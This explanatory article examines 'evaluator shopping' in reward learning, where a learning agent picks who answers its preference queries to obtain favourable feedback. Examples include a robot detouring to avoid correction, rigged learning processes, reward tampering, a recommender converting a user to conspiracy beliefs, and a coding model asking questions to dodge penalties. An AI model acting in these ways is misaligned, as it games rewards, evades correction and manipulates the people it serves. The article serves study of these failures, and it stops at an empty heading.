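# Evaluator shopping: when a learning agent chooses who answers its preference queries

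## What is evaluator shopping?

Evaluator shopping means choosing who answers a question based on the answer they will probably give rather than on what their answer would reveal. The idea belongs to reward learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system works out what people want from their answers instead of following a goal a programmer wrote beforehand. An evaluator is any person or model whose answers such a system uses as evidence or instruction about what to value, such as a paid annotator, a user who clicks a thumbs-up, a teacher, or another AI model acting as judge. The name is modelled on judge shopping, in which a litigant files a lawsuit where a preferred judge is likely to hear it.

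Reward learning exists because many goals are easy to recognise and hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg that a robot could compute from its sensors, but most people can look at two plates and point to the better one. Researchers call the missing formula a reward function. It gives a number to each course of events, and the system tries to make that number large. Reward learning estimates the function from people's answers, so the system's behaviour depends on who gave them.

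### From answers to behaviour

The basic loop has four steps. A system acts, it asks people to judge or compare some of what it did, it infers a reward function from their answers, and it changes its behaviour so as to score higher on that function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran this loop with agents that played Atari games and moved simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the one they preferred. Each pair was a preference query: a question to an evaluator about what is better, acceptable or wanted. The researchers then trained a neural network to assign rewards that would explain the answers, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

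$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the network assigns to the two clips. Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss, and a wide gap makes it nearly certain. (They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since real raters slip even on easy pairs.) With 900 queries and less than an hour of human time, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips.

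Chatbot developers use the same loop under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026) describes the steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Annotators rank a language model's possible outputs, and developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. They then use the result to train a reward model, which can score any output, and tune the language model to produce outputs that score well. ChatGPT also makes a preference query when it shows a user two responses and asks which is better. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that the answers help to train a future reward model. Sometimes the evaluator is itself a language model, which makes feedback easier to scale but can pass on the evaluator's biases.

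In practice the learning and the optimising overlap, although on paper the learning comes first. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward estimate captured only part of the task. Some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long, repetitive rallies. The researchers concluded that people have to keep answering while the agent learns. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), commercial developers rarely run the pipeline only once, and they keep revising the preference data and the reward models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes an unusually fast version, in which the company turned users' reactions to its coding model Composer into rewards and could release a retrained model as often as every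 five hours.

If all the answers to its preference queries are in before optimisation starts, the agent can't affect what it learns about its goal. But if answers keep arriving while it acts, some of its actions will affect which answers arrive, and an optimiser will favour the actions that lead to a reward function it can score well on. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) point out that human feedback is then a target of optimisation.

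An essay on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, describes a delivery robot that puts 60% probability on its user wanting a parcel at home and 40% on the office. The robot finds the reward function that best fits the evidence so far and acts to maximise it, so it sets off for the house. One route passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch, and the user would correct the robot if it had guessed wrong. The robot's current estimate gives no value to delivering to the office, so a correction could only lower the reward it expects. It therefore takes a detour to stay out of sight, although nobody programmed it to evade anyone. If the robot had to ask somebody but could choose whom, the same calculation would favour a person likely to say "home", much as the child in Armstrong and colleagues' running example can settle on an easy career by choosing which parent to ask.

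### Whom a shopper would look for

Evaluators differ in ways that matter to a system that scores by winning approval. The most familiar difference is leniency, since a lenient evaluator approves more often than others do, whatever the quality of the work. Medical schools call lenient examiners doves and strict ones hawks. Meldrum (2025), in *Hawks, doves and ornithological aspirations*, thinks that very few examiners are purely one or the other, and that they probably counteract each other over enough exam stations. The differences can still be large. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* describes one exam in which 46.3% of the candidates who met a particular hawk passed, compared with 66.0% of the rest. In a test of communication skills, examiners' strictness or leniency accounted for 44% of the variation in scores, over four times the share that came from students' ability.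 In another clinical exam, the examiners' share was 12%. The cancelling-out that Meldrum expects depends on candidates not picking their examiners.

AI judges also differ in how strictly they mark. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models mark the same 977 Brazilian practice essays and found a gap of 219 points, on a 1,000-point scale, between the strictest and the most lenient. Yet the judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation measures whether two markers order the essays alike, not how high they score them, so a developer who checked only the correlation would not notice that a judge was lenient.

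This uniform leniency helps the agent only when the query asks for a grade or approval. In a comparison, the formula above depends only on the difference between $R_1$ and $R_2$, so an evaluator who adds the same bonus to everything gives the same answers as one who adds none. To benefit from leniency in comparisons, the agent needs an evaluator who forgives one particular fault and not others.

An uninformed evaluator cannot see the fault. Cold Takes' *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a blog essay, compares training a powerful model to an eight-year-old having to hire an adult to manage their affairs. The child can try out candidates and keep whoever seems to put the most money in the bank, and still not know whether that person is competent and honest or merely good at pleasing a child. Such an evaluator may still be strict about everything they can see. Christiano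 and colleagues met a mild version of this problem with the standard robot tasks, which penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Nobody can see torques directly in a video, so a reward that depended on them would not represent what a human viewer prefers, and the researchers removed the penalty.

The distinction affects which errors can be corrected. Sunkavalli found that calibrating a judge on 30 to 100 essays with known human scores was enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove, which is mainly the judge's constant offset. Adjusting for an offset can't correct for a fault that the evaluator never saw.

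An agreeable evaluator says what the asker seems to want. An agreeable friend, for example, will say yes both to "It's a good haircut, isn't it?" and to "It's a disaster, isn't it?" Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts acquiescence bias, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it among the human biases that could influence raters' judgements. That listing is a reason to look for the effect in preference data, but it does not measure it. Agreeableness would be more useful than leniency to an agent shopping for evaluators, because it also works in comparisons, where the agent only has to hint which option it favours.

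### Who does the choosing

Sometimes the agent picks the evaluator. An agent's policy is its rule for selecting actions, and if "ask Anna" and "ask Ben" are among the actions, training will strengthen whichever leads to the higher score. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces the problem to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. An agent that uses its current values to judge its options gains by steering what it will learn. Saying the agent has a "motive" means only that its choice would change if the scores did, which doesn't require an inner life.

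An algorithm can also make the choice, with the aim of making good use of a limited number of questions. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) built algorithms that decide when to ask and which teacher to ask, weighing accuracy against the cost of each query. In one of their examples, a system that recommends research papers to a doctoral student learns what is relevant by consulting professors, whose judgement ranges from completely random to highly accurate. Freedman and colleagues assume that all the teachers share the same underlying preferences and differ only in how reliably they report them. Under that assumption, being favourable does not make an answer more valuable to the algorithm. If the assumption fails, an algorithm that keeps returning to the teacher it rates as most reliable will also learn that teacher's particular tastes.

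Developers choose the annotators before any of this runs. Coyne lists their decisions: how many annotators to hire, what qualifications to require, whether to draw people at random, and whether to remove someone who gives too many unexpected responses. A developer who drops outliers to clean up noisy data may not favour any particular answer, but the reward model still learns only from the people who stayed.

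Only the agent's own choice of evaluator need involve anything like a motive, but a bias in the answers has the same effect whatever caused it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) presents one plausible and testable source of distortion. If the conditions under which annotators work shift what they reward, the reward model can absorb the shift, and a language model optimised against that reward model can amplify it, even if nobody wanted that result.

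### Telling shopping from its neighbours

In evaluator shopping, an agent changes whose answers it collects without changing anyone's opinion. This distinguishes it from feedback tampering, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. *REALab* (2020) gives the example of a personal assistant whose actions change how its user will later rate it, so that the user comes to approve of behaviour they would not have endorsed at first. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives a cruder example, in which a forum bot rewarded for admitting users who know the password does best by telling everyone the password. Preventing an agent from persuading users will not stop it from choosing among them, or vice versa.

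Evaluator shopping also differs from choosing which questions to ask. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors, generated ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions differed most. This method selects questions by uncertainty and doesn't affect who answers them. It was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than random selection. A system can also gain by not asking anyone. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI must adopt whatever a truthful guard tells it about human preferences. If it expects an inconvenient answer, it does better by not asking, or by forcing the guard to say something else.

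A chooser is shopping for an evaluator, rather than just gathering information, if it picks one it would not have picked had it been indifferent to which answer came back. A person is indifferent if they have no preference between the answers, and a trained system is indifferent if its score does not depend on the answer.

In an invented example, a system has written a summary that is equally likely to be good or bad, and it can send the summary to one of two reviewers at the same price. Reviewer A approves 90% of summaries regardless of quality, so A's verdict leaves the probability that the summary is good at 50%. Reviewer B approves 95% of good summaries and 20% of bad ones, or 57.5% overall. B's approval raises the probability that the summary is good to about 83%, and a rejection lowers it to about 6%. If the system has no stake in the verdict, it should pick B. If it earns a point per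 approval, it should pick A because A approves more often, and this choice is evaluator shopping. A system with a stake doesn't necessarily fail the test, because if the reviewer most likely to approve were also the best informed, it could pick the same reviewer as a system without a stake.

With trained systems, developers can run the test as an experiment by changing the payoff and seeing whether the system still makes the same choice. Something close to this happened at Cursor, though it involved the decision to ask rather than the choice of evaluator. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. From outside, this was hard to tell apart from the behaviour the company wants, which is for Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the rate of editing fell steeply, and Jackson and colleagues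 changed the reward function to stabilise it. Developers can also apply the test to themselves before dropping an annotator, by asking whether they would drop someone who disagreed with the majority just as often in the opposite direction.

An agent's choice of evaluator can pass the test and still be a bad one. *Reward function learning the learning process* describes a household robot that can ask either an adult or an infant whether it should cook or wash. The infant answers at random but is closer, so a robot that adopts the first answer it hears will ask the infant. This isn't shopping, because the robot would ask the infant whichever answer it hoped for, but a random answer now determines its goal.

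## When does the choice of whom to ask decide the answer?

The choice of whom to ask decides the answer whenever the evaluators would answer differently and the learner accepts whatever it hears. An agent can exploit this only if it can predict who would say what. Armstrong and colleagues analyzed this mathematically, using the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue. Depending on what the child believes about its parents, the same learning rule can lead it to discover a goal, receive one by chance, or choose the one it likes.

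### The child's problem

The child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. It asks one parent, once, and adopts the reward function $R_B$ if the answer is "banker" or $R_D$ if the answer is "doctor". Armstrong and colleagues suppose that it is easier to succeed in banking, so $R_B$ gives the child 10 points and $R_D$ gives it 1.

An environment, written $\mu$, gives the probability of each possible next observation for every sequence of past events and every action the agent could take. The only observation here is a parent's answer, so there are four environments, $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{BD}$, $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$. The first letter is the answer the mother would give, and the second is the father's. The child doesn't know which environment it is in, and its prior, $\xi$, is the probability it assigns to each one before it asks.

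A history is the record of what the agent did and observed, $h_n = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_n o_n$. The child acts only once, so there are four complete histories, MB, MD, FB and FD, where MB means that it asked the mother and heard "banker". The reward-learning process, $\rho$, turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions. For the child these are

$$P(R_B \mid MB, \rho) = P(R_B \mid FB, \rho) = 1, \qquad P(R_D \mid MD, \rho) = P(R_D \mid FD, \rho) = 1$$

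The probabilities depend on the answer alone. It makes no difference who gave it, or why the child went to that parent.

The child wants the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward, and the reward function that counts is the one it holds at the end:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

The formula scores each possible history by the reward functions the child would then hold, and weights that score by the history's probability. A policy can therefore score higher by doing better on a given reward function, or by raising the probability of a reward function that gives high scores.

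### Three beliefs about the parents

Suppose the child is certain that its parents agree but has no idea which career they favor, so that $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ each have probability 1/2. Whichever parent it asks, it has an even chance of each career and expects 5.5 points. The parents' shared view determines the right career before the child asks, and asking only reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this uninfluenceable.

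Now suppose all four environments are equally likely, as if each parent had privately tossed a coin. The mother and father will each say "banker" with probability 1/2. The child still expects 5.5 points. It can't make banking more likely by choosing one parent over the other, so the process is unriggable.

It is not uninfluenceable, though. The proof starts by assuming the opposite, that each environment fixes the right career, or at least a probability for each career.

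- A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" must be in $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{BD}$, with equal probability, and the learning rule makes it certain of banking. Two probabilities can average 1 only if both are 1, so banking must be certain in $\mu_{BD}$.
- A child who asks the father and hears "doctor" must be in $\mu_{BD}$ or $\mu_{DD}$, and the rule makes it certain of medicine. By the same reasoning, medicine must be certain in $\mu_{BD}$.

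These can't both be true, so the assumption is false. When the parents disagree, there is no right career for the child to discover, and the answer depends on which parent the child asks. The child doesn't know which parent would give the answer it would score well on.

In the last case, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so $\mu_{BD}$ has probability 1. Asking the mother brings 10 points and asking the father brings 1, so the child asks the mother. This process is riggable, and Armstrong and colleagues comment that it isn't really learning at all. Because the child already knew what the mother would say, ordinary updating would leave its beliefs unchanged, but the rule treats her answer as conclusive.

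Most real beliefs lie somewhere between these cases, and the same arithmetic covers them. The chance of hearing "banker" is $P(\mu_{BB}) + P(\mu_{BD})$ from the mother and $P(\mu_{BB}) + P(\mu_{DB})$ from the father. As *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* notes, the process is unriggable when $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$ are equally likely. Otherwise, since banking is worth 9 points more than medicine, asking the mother gains the child

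$$9 \times \big(P(\mu_{BD}) - P(\mu_{DB})\big)$$

If two parents disagree 40% of the time and each favours banking in half of those disagreements, the agent gains nothing by choosing whom to ask. If the mother is always the one who favours banking, choosing her is worth 3.6 points. For an agent that shops for evaluators, the amount of disagreement therefore matters less than whether it leans predictably one way, which is why a lenient evaluator is valuable.

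### The two conditions

A process is uninfluenceable, given the prior, if there is some rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities over reward functions to each environment, such that for every reward function and every complete history

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

On the right-hand side, the history matters only through what it reveals about the environment. The agent's actions may give it better or worse evidence, but they do not affect the reward function in any other way.

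Defining unriggability requires an average of reward functions. Half of $R_B$ plus half of $R_D$ is itself a reward function, which gives the child 5.5 points. The average after a complete history is $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$. A process is unriggable if, from every history so far, $h_m$, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. In other words, nothing the agent does can shift the reward function it expects to end up with. With four equally likely environments, this expectation is $(R_B + R_D)/2$ whichever parent the child asks. With a mother certain to say "banker" and a father certain to say "doctor", it is $R_B$ for one choice and $R_D$ for the other.

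Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because beliefs about facts obey a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain can expect the forecast to change their mind, but not to push the figure up on average, since otherwise they should have raised it already. Likewise, however the agent acts, its probability for each environment, averaged over the histories that might follow, equals its probability now. Putting this into the definition of uninfluenceability gives

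$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\big] = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the complete histories that could follow $h_m$ under the policy $\pi$. The policy has disappeared from the right-hand side.

The agent can still decide how much to find out. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a coin has landed out of sight, and the face it shows determines the agent's goal. An agent that looks becomes certain of one goal or the other, with even chances, and an agent that doesn't look stays at 50-50, so the average is the same. But an agent that picks up the coin and sets it to heads changes the average. A rule such as "start at 50-50 and update on the last face seen" fits both looking and setting, so a designer can't tell that a process is safe just because it has a prior and an update.

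Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, suggested a comparison with treatment effects. A drug can have no average effect because it helps as many patients as it harms. Unriggability resembles a zero average effect of the agent's decisions on its reward function, and uninfluenceability resembles a zero effect in every individual case. Carey offered this only as a guess, but it fits the example of the parents who toss coins. In $\mu_{BD}$, asking the mother instead of the father changes the answer from doctor to banker, and in $\mu_{DB}$ the reverse happens.

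### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse (Theorem 4). For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives each observation the same probability as the original does and leads to the same average reward function after every history. A policy's value depends on the process only through that average, so both processes have the same best policies. The uninfluenceable process may have a different prior and a different set of environments, which can always be the set of all deterministic environments.

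For the parents who toss coins, the original four environments are enough, but the reward functions become peculiar. If both parents would say "banker", the right function is $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$. If both would say "doctor", it is $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$, and if they disagree it is half of each. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" is equally likely to be in $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{BD}$, and so averages

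$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B$$

which is what the original rule prescribes. But in some families the child would now count success as a doctor as a loss, which neither parent recommended. The theorem guarantees that the child behaves as if it were discovering a fact. It doesn't guarantee that the fact is anything people care about.

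*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more natural version of the example, in which a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. There are now only two environments, one for each opinion, and asking reveals which one is real. From the child's perspective, the answers have the same probabilities as before.

The two stories differ if the child finds a diary. The ghost's diary would change what the child expects from both parents equally, so the child would still gain nothing by choosing between them. But suppose the mother's diary reveals exactly what she would say. If that is "banker", the child asks her. If it is "doctor", the child asks the father, who is still equally likely to give either answer. The chance of ending up a banker rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the expected score from 5.5 to 7.75. The process is therefore riggable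 if the child has the option of reading the mother's diary.

An agent that deals repeatedly with the same evaluators can learn from their past answers who tends to say yes, even if it knows nothing about them at first and keeps no separate record. The agent's initial ignorance is therefore a poor safeguard against evaluator shopping.

### Paying for an easier goal

So far the child has lost nothing by asking its mother. Armstrong and colleagues then add a 1-point penalty for asking her under both reward functions. The mother will still say "banker" and the father "doctor".

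| | Points according to $R_B$ | Points according to $R_D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Child asks the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| Child asks the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But the child ends up with $R_B$ if it asks the mother and $R_D$ if it asks the father, so it compares the 9 in the top left with the 1 in the bottom right and asks the mother. It would still ask her for any penalty below 9 points. With a penalty of 8, it would become a banker and score 2 points, although asking the father would have scored 10 by a banker's standard.

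Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this if, under every reward function the process could return, its best outcome is worse than another policy's worst outcome. Rohin Shah, reviewing the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, gives the example of a student, Sandra, who can talk her teacher into a later deadline. For any given deadline, her best plan is to start the project today, but she spends today persuading the teacher instead.

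With an unriggable process, the best policy never sacrifices reward in this way. The agent expects the same average reward function whatever it does, so a policy that does better on all the candidates also has the higher value. By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

Relabelling replaces each reward function with another but keeps the rule for which history leads to which label. A mix of two functions must become the same mix of their replacements. The penalty for asking the mother is a relabelling. The same answers still make the child a banker or a doctor, but both reward functions now give a point less whenever the child asks her. The general proof uses the same idea. If two actions lead to different expected reward functions, one can choose replacements so that the first action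 scores a point lower under every reward function but leads to one that gives higher rewards.

Theorem 7 allows a riggable process to waste no reward in its current form. When asking the mother carries no penalty, for example, the child rigs its career without sacrificing any reward. But developers use reward learning because they don't know the right reward function in advance, so they can hardly rule out reward functions that would lead the agent to waste reward.

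### What the conditions leave open

Unriggability fixes only the average, so an agent may be able to gain without changing it. In Shah's example, Sandra gets early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, with as many of each as before. The chess example of Armstrong and colleagues, in which an agent reverses the rule linking a coin toss to its goal, works on the same principle. An agent shopping for evaluators might arrange for strict ones to judge its easy work and lenient ones to judge its hard work. Shah thinks the deadline scheme would probably count as uninfluenceable too, depending on the formalisation.

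A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* objects that neither condition protects the evaluator. If an agent is certain that its goal is to make its teacher smile as much as possible, nothing can change that goal, so the process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The objection is correct. The conditions stop an agent from steering towards one reward function rather than another, but they don't help if all the candidates are bad.

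The commenter's other, more damaging worry is that both conditions are relative to the agent's prior, which may be wrong. If the child is certain that its parents agree, its learning process is uninfluenceable by definition, even if they actually disagree. The child then has no reason to favour either parent, but its career still depends on which one it happens to ask.

An observer can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether its learning process is riggable. A child that asks its mother in order to become a banker acts exactly like one whose single fixed goal is to earn 10 points for hearing "banker" and 1 for hearing "doctor". The observer has to examine the learning rule and the prior to tell them apart.

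### What the agent has to be trying to do

The whole account assumes an agent that knows how each answer would change its reward function, and that scores its plans by the function it will have at the end. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much depends on the second assumption. Their test case is a small grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function wrongly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also walk onto a tile that changes the function directly. What an ideal agent does depends on how it scores its plans:

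- If it maximises whatever reward it will receive, it changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both count, and collects both.
- If it judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and gathers rocks.
- If it judges by its present function and plans as though it would always keep that function, it neither avoids the user nor touches the settings. It gathers diamonds, as intended.
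- If it treats the user's correction as evidence about a hidden, correct reward function, it goes to the user as soon as it can.

The child in the parents example belongs with the first of these, because it accepts whichever reward function gives the most reward at the end. The fourth design, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, is uninfluenceable. They show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent could have only one reason to affect the user's data, which is to make it more informative. One assumption is that the data doesn't directly affect the world or the rewards. The designer also has to specify how the data relates to the true reward function. The agent can't check this relationship because it never observes that function.

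Armstrong showed how to translate between the two frameworks, and Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as akin to an incentive for feedback tampering. But rigging and tampering aren't quite the same when an agent chooses its evaluators. For Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers only if it breaks a condition the user was relying on, such as not dodging corrections. A child allowed to ask either parent breaks no condition by asking its mother. Similarly, an agent can rig its goal without tampering unless its designers have said how it should choose its evaluators.

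### Which training methods fit

The account applies to a training method if the agent's actions affect whose answers it receives, those answers affect the score for those same actions, and the optimisation is strong enough to find the connection. The agent doesn't have to reason about any of this. In Armstrong and colleagues' gridworld experiments, agents learned to rig their goals by trial and error.

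Standard RLHF mostly isn't evaluator shopping, because the language model optimises against a reward model that is already fixed. Repeating the cycle brings it closer, since a model's outputs can influence the next reward model. But if training credits each output only with its score under the current reward model, it doesn't reward an output for raising scores under the next one. A model that already aimed for high future scores might still plan across rounds. A model can also influence its annotators without choosing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF can lead a model to win over annotators by flattery or by hiding information, because they judge its responses after the fact.

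Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning come closer. They earn reward when a user clicks, so their score depends on the user's current tastes, which earlier recommendations may have shaped. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first push loses 100 points by his original standards, but each later one earns 100 by his new standards, so the system gains by converting him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, influencing the user becomes optimal over a long enough horizon whenever the new standards allow a higher average reward than the old ones. The example concerns one person who changes, but the calculation would be the same if the system could give up 100 points to replace Bob with somebody easier to please.

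Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, but it doesn't solve the problem in general. Carroll and colleagues point to clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and loses the system its users' trust only later. The child asking for career advice has a horizon of a single step and still goes to their mother. Even the most short-sighted agent has a reason to shop for an evaluator if choosing one is part of the action that the evaluator's answer will score. Cursor's Composer had part of this opportunity, since it could choose whether to ask a user something, but not which user to serve.

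Other methods ask questions while they act or learn and still don't fit, because an easier goal earns them nothing. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have a robot aim its preference queries at the features of a task that it is unsure about. In simulation, this beat the standard method of choosing queries by up to 30.8% when queries were few. The robot chooses a question for what the answer would resolve, not for how easily it could satisfy the resulting reward function. The mathematical analysis in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) counts an error whenever the agent's action differs from the best action under the user's actual preferences, whatever the agent has recorded about them. An agent that collected convenient answers would only make more errors. (The analysis also assumes that users answer clarifying questions truthfully.)

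Assistance games, in which an assistant and a person share a goal that only the person knows at first, provide the clearest contrast. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft. Each round, the program picks a house from a dataset and shows it to a simulated human but not to the assistant. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, based on that house. The simulated human needed about 200 building actions alone and 158 with the assistant, which built 27% of the house. Like the child, the assistant learned about its goal while acting, but it couldn't gain from misleading evidence because nothing it saw could change which house was used for scoring.

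Laidlaw and colleagues could score the assistant this way because the right house was specified in their program. With real people, nobody can look up the true goal, so the assistant has to infer it from what they do. Shah explains how this can go wrong in a reply to Armstrong and colleagues. Alice prefers apples to bananas, and a robot infers her taste from whichever fruit she eats. Apples are easier for the robot to grip, so if training rewards it according to what it has inferred, it will learn to throw away the bananas. Alice then eats an apple, and the robot concludes that she likes apples. That conclusion is right, but the robot would have reached it even if she had preferred bananas.

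Shah blames the fixed update rule, because training improves the robot's actions but not the way it interprets evidence. In 2020 he thought that most reward-learning systems of the time would have this problem if their optimisers were powerful enough. He prefers assistance games because they reward the assistant for gathering good evidence, though he says a wrong prior or update rule can still mislead it. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process will be riggable if humans can modify it while it runs, so avoiding the problem means settling a great deal rigorously in advance.

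## When is it safe to pick the most informative evaluator?

Picking the most informative evaluator is safe if the learner interprets each person's answers correctly and the answers are about something that stays the same whoever the learner asks. Most published methods for choosing evaluators assume both. Choosing between evaluators is worthwhile because people differ in what they know and how much their time costs. Freedman and colleagues note that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three well-known RLHF projects, yet all three treated their feedback as if it came from a single teacher. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) treats choosing the annotator as a separate step from choosing the question, and includes both people and language models as candidates.

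### How much an answer tells the learner

A learner can estimate what an evaluator's answer will be worth before asking for it. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact is 1 bit when both possibilities are equally likely, and 0 bits when the learner is sure. The expected information gain from asking evaluator $e$ is the average drop in uncertainty that the answer will bring:

$$\text{EIG}(e) = H(W) - \sum_y P(y \mid e)\, H(W \mid y, e)$$

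Here $W$ is the unknown fact, $y$ runs over the possible answers, and $H$ is the uncertainty. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses an equivalent definition, the mutual information between the answer and the unknown, to choose questions for an expert. In the earlier two-reviewer example, the reviewer who approves 90% of all summaries provides 0 bits, and the discerning one provides about 0.48. The formula averages over the answers without favouring any of them, so a learner that maximises only this quantity has no incentive to seek a particular verdict.

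To calculate the gain, the learner needs an evaluator model, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible truth. The usual one is the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability that a teacher prefers option $i$ to option $j$ as

$$P(i \succ j \mid \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta U(i)}}{e^{\beta U(i)} + e^{\beta U(j)}}$$

where $U$ is the utility of each option and $\beta$ is the teacher's rationality. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for their video clips. If one option is worth one unit more than the other, a teacher with $\beta = 0$ picks the better one half the time, a teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks it 73% of the time, and a teacher with $\beta = 4$ picks it 98% of the time. With a gap of three units, the teacher with $\beta = 1$ is right 95% of the time.

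Merker and colleagues use a version with a separate $\beta$ for each feature of the options. A $\beta$ of zero means the person paid no attention to that feature, so their answer gives no evidence about it. A learner using such a model would not mistake an uninformed evaluator's approval for evidence that a hidden fault is harmless, provided it knew what the evaluator had failed to see.

### Three professors

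Freedman and colleagues study the choice of teacher in a model they call the Hidden Utility Bandit. (In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with uncertain payoffs.) At each step the agent either pulls an arm, which produces a random item, or pays a teacher to compare two items. The agent earns the utility of each item it draws but never sees how much it earned, so it can learn what the items are worth only by asking teachers. It knows every teacher's rationality and fee from the start.

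In the paper-recommendation example, the arms are conferences. Application papers are worth 8 to the doctoral student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. At ICLR, 80% of the papers are about applications and 20% are theory, for an average of 6.6. At ICML, 20% are about applications and 80% are benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. But if application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and ICML would be the better recommendation. The system therefore has to learn how much better application papers are, not just that they are better. It can ask three professors, with rationalities of 0, 0.01 and 50. They charge nothing, but the system can't make a recommendation on a day it spends asking.

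Their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, tracks the probability of each possible combination of utilities and conference contents. Before each step, a planner called POMCPOW simulates possible futures, including the answers each professor might give and the recommendations that would follow. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to add more reward through later recommendations than asking takes away.

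Freedman and colleagues ran the algorithm 25 times on each of 20 recommendation problems, with 1,000 steps per run. It recommended the best conference about twice as often as a system that picked conferences blindly. They also tested a version that decided when to ask a professor but was assigned one at random. The version that chose its professor earned more throughout and estimated the utilities much more accurately. The version with random professors recommended the three conferences about equally often and usually failed to identify the best one.

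This is a large advantage, but the example favors selection. A professor with a rationality of 0 answers at random. One with a rationality of 0.01 is hardly better: he prefers application papers to benchmarks 50.75% of the time when the gap is three units and 50.25% of the time when it is one. It would take about 40,000 of his answers to tell those two rates apart with any confidence. Picking a professor at random therefore wastes about two questions in three, and most of the gain probably comes from avoiding those two professors. Selection would help less in a pool of roughly competent annotators.

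The simulated professors also make exactly the kind of mistakes the algorithm assumes, which real people may not. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared methods that choose their questions with versions that draw them at random. When the preference labels came from a real crowd, no method outperformed its random version. That test concerned the choice of questions, not teachers, but it is a reason to discount gains shown only in simulation.

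### When a less reliable teacher tells more

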